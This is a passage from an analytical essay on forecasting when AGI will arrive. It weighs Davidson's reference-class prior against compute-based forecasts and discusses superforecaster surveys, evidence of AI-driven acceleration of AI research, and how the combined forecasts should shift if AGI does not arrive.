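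The weight given to the compute forecast now affects both ends of the distribution. In the older pair of forecasts, raising that weight by 0.1 increased the probability of advanced AI by 2030 by 0.2 percentage points. In the new pair, the same change increases the probability before 2037 by about seven points, because the compute model gives 74% and the reference-class prior gives 2.6%.

The combined median is also less stable than either forecast alone would suggest, because it depends heavily on the weights. With equal weights, the combined probability reaches 48–50% by 2050, and the compute forecast adds little probability after that. A weight of 0.6 on the compute forecast puts the median in the early 2040s, while a weight of 0.4 puts it around 2100 or later.

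### How strong the evidence has to be

The 10-to-1 update gives a 21% chance of AGI before 2037, barely more than half the 38% from the average. The prior is so low that even strong evidence leaves a modest probability. The table shows results for other strengths of evidence, all assuming that the compute forecast is equally likely whatever date after 2036 AGI arrives.

| Evidence in favour of arrival before 2037 | AGI before 2037 | After 2100 or never |
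|---|---|---|
| 3 to 1 | 8% | 79% |
| 10 to 1 | 21% | 67% |
| 30 to 1 | 45% | 47% |
| 100 to 1 | 73% | 23% |

Someone who starts from this prior needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 100 to 1 to reach Kokotajlo's 74%. A compute forecast alone may not be that strong. If there is a one-in-ten chance that forecasters in 2026 would have arrived at dates around 2030 regardless of the true date, the forecast's ratio can't exceed 10 to 1. A higher ratio requires either a better reason to think the forecast tracks the true date or separate evidence, such as what AI systems can already do.

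The first-trial probability also affects the update much more than the average. With a first-trial probability of 1/1000 instead of 1/300, the 10-to-1 update gives 9% before 2037, and with 1/100 it gives 37%. The equal average stays between 37% and 40%. Davidson considers this whole range of first-trial probabilities reasonable, so a forecaster who updates should report results for more than one. The average is stable because half its weight goes to a forecast that the first-trial probability doesn't affect, so its stability isn't evidence that it is accurate.

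Taking the geometric mean of the odds, the method Epoch AI used for expert opinions, gives 22% before 2037. This is almost the same as the result of the 10-to-1 update because, with equal weights, the geometric mean multiplies the prior's odds by the square root of the ratio of the model's odds to the prior's. That ratio is about 103 here, so the multiplier is about 10. This moves the forecast halfway from the prior to the model on a logarithmic scale of odds.

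For the older pair, the linear and geometric averages never differed by more than about four percentage points at the dates in the table (29% and 25% for 2050). The gap is now 16 points for arrival before 2037. Epoch AI found that the choice of method mattered less for the judgement-based forecasts, which disagreed less and had thinner tails. By 2026, the prior and the compute forecasts also disagreed about the near term, where the choice of method had begun to matter too.

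### Differences of milestone and date

Kokotajlo's distribution is for TED-AI, which must match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Davidson's AGI must meet about the same standard, performing such tasks as well as any human, but it must also cost no more than a human would. This cost condition might make a compute-based distribution for AGI somewhat later.

The distribution is also Kokotajlo's overall view, not his model's raw output, so combining it with the prior may count some obstacles twice, mostly at the late end of the timeline.

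*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives raw model probabilities for the arrival of the automated coder. On Halstead's settings, these are 70% by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. An equal average with the prior would lower them to 35% and 46%. These figures are not probabilities of AGI, because a company could stop needing human programmers while AI still failed at much other work.

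Subtracting medians is an unsafe way to convert between milestones, because the result can misstate the typical time between them. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt put the full automation of AI research at around 2030 or 2031, and his median for AI that beats all humans on the job at around 2033. Yet he expected the second milestone within about a year of the first, and noted that the gap between the medians was larger than the median gap. This can happen if, in three equally likely futures, AI research is automated in 2028, 2030 and 2032, and AI beats all humans on the job in 2038, 2031 and 2033 respectively. The medians are 2030 and 2033, three years apart, but the median gap is one year.

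Kokotajlo's distribution predates the AI Futures Project's 2026 forecast updates. In April the project moved its TED-AI medians about a year and a half earlier, and its later updates that year moved the forecasts earlier again. The table above therefore understates the near-term probabilities for anyone who accepts the newer forecasts. The prior's contribution to the long tail would not change.

### Which decisions depend on which figure

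The near-term probability matters most for work that will be worthless if AI transforms the world before the work can have an effect. Ord gives the example of a book, which takes about five years to plan, write, publish and have an effect. He thinks there is about a one-in-five chance of transformative AI within five years, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. He once assumed the loss would be larger, and he now thinks he was wrong to treat time pressure as a decisive reason against writing another book.

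The same calculation for a project that pays off at the start of 2033 gives these results:

| Rule | Value the project keeps |
|---|---|
| Calendar-year prior | 98% |
| Prior updated 10 to 1 for arrival before 2037 | 87% |
| Equal average | 70% |
| Compute-based forecast sound with probability 0.8 | 52% |
| Compute-based forecast | 41% |

Suppose the alternative is a project that is 60% as valuable but produces its benefits immediately. Averaging the two forecasts equally favours the slower project, while giving the compute forecast a weight of 0.8 favours the quicker one. With the older pair of forecasts, every combination rule would have favoured the slower project, since even the highest combined probability for 2030 left it with 86% of its value. The arithmetic omits another of Ord's considerations, that few people work on AI safety and governance now compared with the number he expects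 later, which may by itself make direct work today more valuable.

Decisions about precautions against a disaster depend less on the combination rule. Ord compares a government that ignores early arrival to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and plans as if it won't. The combined probabilities of arrival before 2029 range from 4% to 17%. If the burden of a precaution is small compared with the possible loss, a government should take it at either end of that range.

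The value of slow work depends on the chance that several decades remain. Ord's examples of work whose benefits come late include founding a research field, building an organisation and training students. Giving What We Can, the charity pledge group he helped start in 2009, took 17 years to pass 10,000 members. A new field that needs until 2050 to mature has about a 50% chance of enough time under the equal average, and about 25% if the compute forecast gets a weight of 0.8. Someone who expects the mature field to do four times as much good as a quick project would still choose the field under the equal average, but would be close to indifferent at 0.8.

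The probability after 2100 affects fewer choices. A researcher planning a career need not care whether AGI arrives in 2110 or 2900, but the difference matters to a foundation deciding whether to spend its money this century or preserve it for the next. The foundation needs more than a single figure for "after 2100 or never". Nearly half of the calendar-year prior's tail falls between 2100 and 2500. Davidson's overall forecast also includes the possibility that AGI can never exist, and that part of the probability remains however long the foundation waits.

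## How forecasters weighed the two views as AI advanced

In an appendix, Davidson distinguishes between whether his method for setting a prior applies to a project and whether it helps. It applies when a forecaster is deeply uncertain about how hard the project is and knows of no date by which it must finish. It stops helping once the evidence it leaves out becomes "highly reliable and informative", because the forecaster might as well form an overall view directly.

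### Whether anyone can measure progress towards AGI

Davidson describes two common ways for a project to reach that point. People may be able to measure their progress, as with the number of transistors on a chip, or the project may give clear signs long before it is complete, as a large civilisation on Mars presumably would. In the second case, the prior might still help forecast when the signs will appear.

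By late 2026, AI research offered some evidence of both kinds. The best measurement of speed comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the study behind that November's earlier forecasts. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the team spent 11 weeks on internal performance data, staffing records and surveys, and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

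There are also early signs that AI is speeding up AI research. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, cites Anthropic's estimate that Claude models led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Cotra, who now works at METR but took no part in the study, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic seems to have crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. If the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people in every field, within a year.

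People still disagree about how reliable this evidence is. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, and METR says much of that material had several plausible interpretations. According to Lorica, the estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included.

Tadepalli suspects that extra compute for experiments explains much of the acceleration, since METR ruled out only faster growth in training compute. Tadepalli also distrusts Anthropic staff's reports of their own productivity. If AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was 40% of headcount, which implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times.

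Even a reliable rate of progress can't give forecasters a date unless they know what level of capability AI must reach. Someone forecasting transistor counts can name the count they are waiting for, but Lifland and colleagues conceded in August that they could not say what time horizon an automated coder needs. The threshold for AGI is even vaguer. Toby Ord's essay for Forethought mentions a February 2026 article in *Nature* arguing that current systems already count as AGI, though Ord's own standard is somewhat higher. The rate of progress has not been constant either, having changed in 2024 and apparently again in 2026.

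On this evidence, Davidson's test gives different results for different milestones. For the automation of AI research, forecasters can watch the share of automated work rise from month to month, and a base rate that starts in 1956 adds little. For AGI, they still have to guess how long automation will take to spread from AI research to other fields. A base rate could help there, but it would have to come from projects that stalled or succeeded late in their development, whereas Davidson's reference classes describe how long projects take from the start.

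### Superforecasters and the Direct Approach

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Over four months, 80 superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting geopolitical events) and 89 experts answered forecasting questions about catastrophic risks and tried to persuade one another. Some questions matched inputs to the Direct Approach, Epoch AI's compute model based on a scaling law. Rose Hadshar and the institute put the tournament's answers into the 2023 version of that model and compared its output with the forecasters' own beliefs.

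| | Epoch AI's inputs | Superforecasters' inputs | Experts' inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in spending on the largest training run | 34–91% | 6–11% | 6–20% |
| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | 1.6–4.5 times | 1.2–1.6 times | 1.4–1.7 times |
| Model's median date for TAI | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |
| Model's probability of TAI by 2070 | 76% | 53% | 65% |
| Forecasters' own probability of TAI by 2070 | – | 3.75% | 16% |

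Using the superforecasters' slower growth rates lowers the model's probability by 23 percentage points. The result still differs from their own forecast by 49 points.

Falling back on a prior like Davidson's does not explain the gap. His overall forecast gives about 15% by 2070, on a straight line between his figures for 2050 and 2100, and no weighted average of 53% and 15% can be as low as 3.75%. Even the calendar-year rule with a first-trial probability of 1/1000, the bottom of Davidson's preferred range, gives 4.3% for the years from 2023 to 2070. To update from 15% to 3.75%, a forecaster would need evidence more than four times as likely if TAI does not arrive by 2070 as if it does. The experts' 16% could be a weighted average, but only if the compute model gets about 3% of the weight.

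The definitions differ, however, and that may explain most of it. The survey counted TAI as having arrived when world GDP in some year exceeds 115% of its previous annual peak. The Direct Approach estimates when developers can train a system able to do a scientist's work, which need not raise growth to 15% a year. If such growth requires such a system, then

P(15% growth by 2070) = P(system by 2070) × P(growth by 2070, given the system)

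The superforecasters' figures are consistent with a 7% chance that explosive growth follows, and the experts' figures with about 25%. So a superforecaster could accept the model completely and still answer 3.75%. Other forecasts in the tournament support this reading, since superforecasters doubted explosive growth much more than AGI. They gave a 20.5% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists, and about 75% by 2100, far above Davidson's 11% and 20%.

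Hadshar warns that the comparison uses only some of the model's inputs, and that Epoch AI had research produced after the tournament closed in October 2022. Even so, the superforecasters' inputs have proved inaccurate. They expected the largest run of 2024 to cost $35 million. If spending then grew 11% a year, the top of their range, no run would cost as much as Grok 4's $490 million until about 2049.

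A later survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), asked about AGI directly. It defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms 90% of professionals at nearly all non-physical work, for at most five times the cost. Superforecasters gave an 80% chance that most of the institute's panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, with a median year of 2047 if that happens. This implies roughly a 40% chance by 2047. Because the earlier question didn't ask about AGI directly, the jump from 3.75% is weak evidence of how far anyone changed their mind.

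### Adjusting by judgement

Samotsvety, a team of forecasters known for its results in prediction competitions, shifted from outside-view models of AGI towards inside-view ones. Updating the weights on the models cannot produce that shift if the only evidence is that time has passed without AGI, because each such year moves weight towards the model that predicted a long wait. The case for the shift has to come from what AI systems can do, and Davidson's prior makes no predictions about that.

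The AI Futures Project uses judgement to adjust two inputs to its compute model. It says that in April 2026 Kokotajlo cut the time horizon he thought an automated coder needs because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. Its test results also helped to shorten the forecasters' estimates of how long time horizons take to double. Using one release to adjust two separate inputs is not necessarily double counting, but both changes brought the forecast date forward.

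The project also gave some weight to repeated predictions by researchers at AI companies that AI would soon automate their own work. It reasoned that if nobody at the companies expected this to happen by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it, so the fact that some did was weak evidence in favour.

In November the forecasters had to choose among dates for a superhuman AI researcher that ran from February 2027 to mid-2028. The earliest date came from simulations that matched METR's estimate. That date moved later when Lifland and colleagues also required the simulations to match a smaller speed-up for the previous May. They chose 2027 by judging which results to trust. The methods they list do not include base rates from other fields of research.

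Ord argued in March 2026 for much wider distributions. He says so many informed people disagree about timelines that a forecaster could justify a narrow distribution only by assuming the others are very unlikely to see things more clearly. The experts' own distributions, he adds, are already broad. Kokotajlo, a leading proponent of short timelines, then had a median of 2030 but gave a 10% chance to dates more than about 25 years away. Ord suggests that a reasonable approach would be to mix the 2023 forecasts of Kokotajlo, Cotra and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI who expects slower progress. Since 2023, Kokotajlo had moved his distribution later and Erdil had moved his earlier.

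Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years away. He therefore gives a 10% chance that it arrives after about 2126, compared with 79% under Davidson's calendar-year prior. A weighted average of that prior and other forecasts could match Ord's 10% only if the prior had at most about 13% of the weight.

His argument supports a broad distribution better than it supports any particular tail. Because experts disagree about the date, most of them must be wrong, but they have read the same papers and watched the same systems, so they could all miss the same obstacle. The spread of their opinions doesn't measure that risk. Forecasters can use a reference class to try to estimate it, by counting how many earlier ambitions succeeded.

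### How the early forecasts fared

Scott Alexander's retrospective on Astral Codex Ten explains why Cotra badly underestimated algorithmic progress. She relied mainly on the ImageNet study that Davidson also used, which implies a gain of about 68% a year. She lowered this to about 30%, partly because researchers can optimize directly for a benchmark but had no way to do so for a transformative system. Alexander thinks her estimate was too low because ImageNet had become an easy task, with the best improvements already made, and efficiency rises faster on hard tasks. The XPT question on algorithms also used ImageNet, so the superforecasters' input had the same weakness.

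The biological comparisons, which critics attacked most, affect the forecast far less than correcting the growth rates does. According to Alexander, the high and low anchors roughly cancel out, and the forecast barely changes if one keeps only the anchor for a brain-sized system that learns tasks lasting hours to days.

Averaging Cotra's model equally with the reference-class prior, to guard against errors in the model, moved the median forecast from 2052 to about 2110. But the model's largest known error had already made its forecast too late. A long-tailed prior protects a forecaster against obstacles that the model leaves out, but not against progress faster than the model assumes. To account for faster progress, the forecaster needs wider ranges for the model's inputs. Alexander cites Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, who criticised Cotra for using single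 values for important inputs where she should have used distributions.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated it the most, AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had expected models to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September. Most forecasters expected METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate to reach three hours by the end of the year, and it did so in April.

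By Todd's account, nobody knew in early 2025 whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would continue or return to its earlier pace. Todd's forecasts were often halfway between the two, much like an equal average of an inside view and a base rate. The faster trend continued, so those forecasts were too slow.

Mathematics produced the largest surprise. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important problems. Davidson's reference class with the best data gave a conjecture a 1/170 chance of being solved each year, but that rate was based on the work of human mathematicians and stopped being a useful guide once AI began doing the work. Davidson put little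 weight on that class, but his others also consist of projects that people carried out.

Nobody can yet check forecasts of AGI itself, so these retrospectives cannot score them. The misses also share a cause, so a dozen of them are weaker evidence against cautious forecasters than a dozen independent misses would be. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. The XPT survey used GDP as its measure, so this record does not show that the superforecasters' 3.75% was too low.

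### Patel's change of mind and Erdil's 2040

Early in 2026, Dwarkesh Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November, Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. AI's progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change. AI has been better at proving results than at asking important new questions, which limits its value to mathematicians. Patel thinks this weakness matters much less in AI research, because companies mostly want to know whether a training method works, and they can test that without a new theory.

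Erdil's forecasts have moved less. His median for the full automation of remote work was 2045 in Ord's essay, and Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that his median for full automation is 2040. Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, will produce systems better than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts that chance above 50%.

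Both forecasts are far above the reference-class prior, even though they concern a more demanding milestone. The calendar-year rule gives AGI about a 0.5% chance before 2029. Erdil's 20% implies odds nearly fifty times as high, while moving from 20% to 50% multiplies the odds by only four. The public argument between short and long timelines is therefore mostly about how to interpret evidence that Davidson's observer doesn't have.

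Patel's reason for changing the forecast is sound to the extent that AI research resembles mathematics. It is weaker support for the date for experts in every field, because many of them work on problems where nobody can check an answer quickly. Erdil's later median allows more time for that difficulty.

### What a few years without AGI would show

Suppose a forecaster ends 2026 giving equal weight to the calendar-year prior and the distribution Kokotajlo held in early 2026, and AGI does not arrive.

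| No AGI by the start of | Chance of this under the prior | Chance under the compute-based forecast | Updated weight on the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 99.5% | 79% | 56% |
| 2033 | 98% | 41% | 71% |
| 2037 | 97% | 26% | 79% |

Two years without advanced AI would hardly change the weights on the two views, but ten would favour the reference-class prior by nearly four to one. The forecasts of November 2026 can be tested sooner. If a forecaster gives TED-AI a 50% chance of arriving before 2028, the middle of the AI Futures Project's range, then its failure to arrive in 2027 could raise the weight on the prior from 50% to 67%.

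AGI's arrival before 2029 would be far more decisive. The early-2026 forecast gives it a 21% chance, about forty times the prior's figure, so it would cut the prior's weight from 50% to between 2% and 3%. It would show that people with access to the excluded evidence should have relied on it, but it would not prove that Davidson's isolated observer had been unreasonable, since unlikely things happen.

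Ten years without AGI would also raise the probability that it arrives after 2100 or never, from 42–47% under the equal average to roughly 70%. Almost all of that increase comes from giving the compute-based forecast less weight. The prior's own figure rises only from 83% to 86%, and its probability of AGI in the next year falls from 1/370 to 1/380. If AGI hasn't arrived by 2029, which has a probability of about 80% on Erdil's view, the odds shift from that view towards the prior by a factor of only about 1.2.

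Nobody can realistically wait long enough to test the shape of the long tail. The central rule has one virtual success. A version with half a virtual success and the same first-trial probability gives a much higher probability to waits of several thousand years, but its predictions for this century are nearly identical. It would take about 2,000 more years without AGI to double the odds on that version relative to the central rule.

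Forecasters can learn more about the method by applying it to other goals. Davidson suggests listing the technologies that people in 1920 expected to be important in the twentieth century, and checking whether his approach would have given well-calibrated forecasts of which arrived. He also proposes collecting the central aims of many scientific fields and counting how many the fields achieved, which would be better evidence for the first-trial probability than his list of 11 successes.
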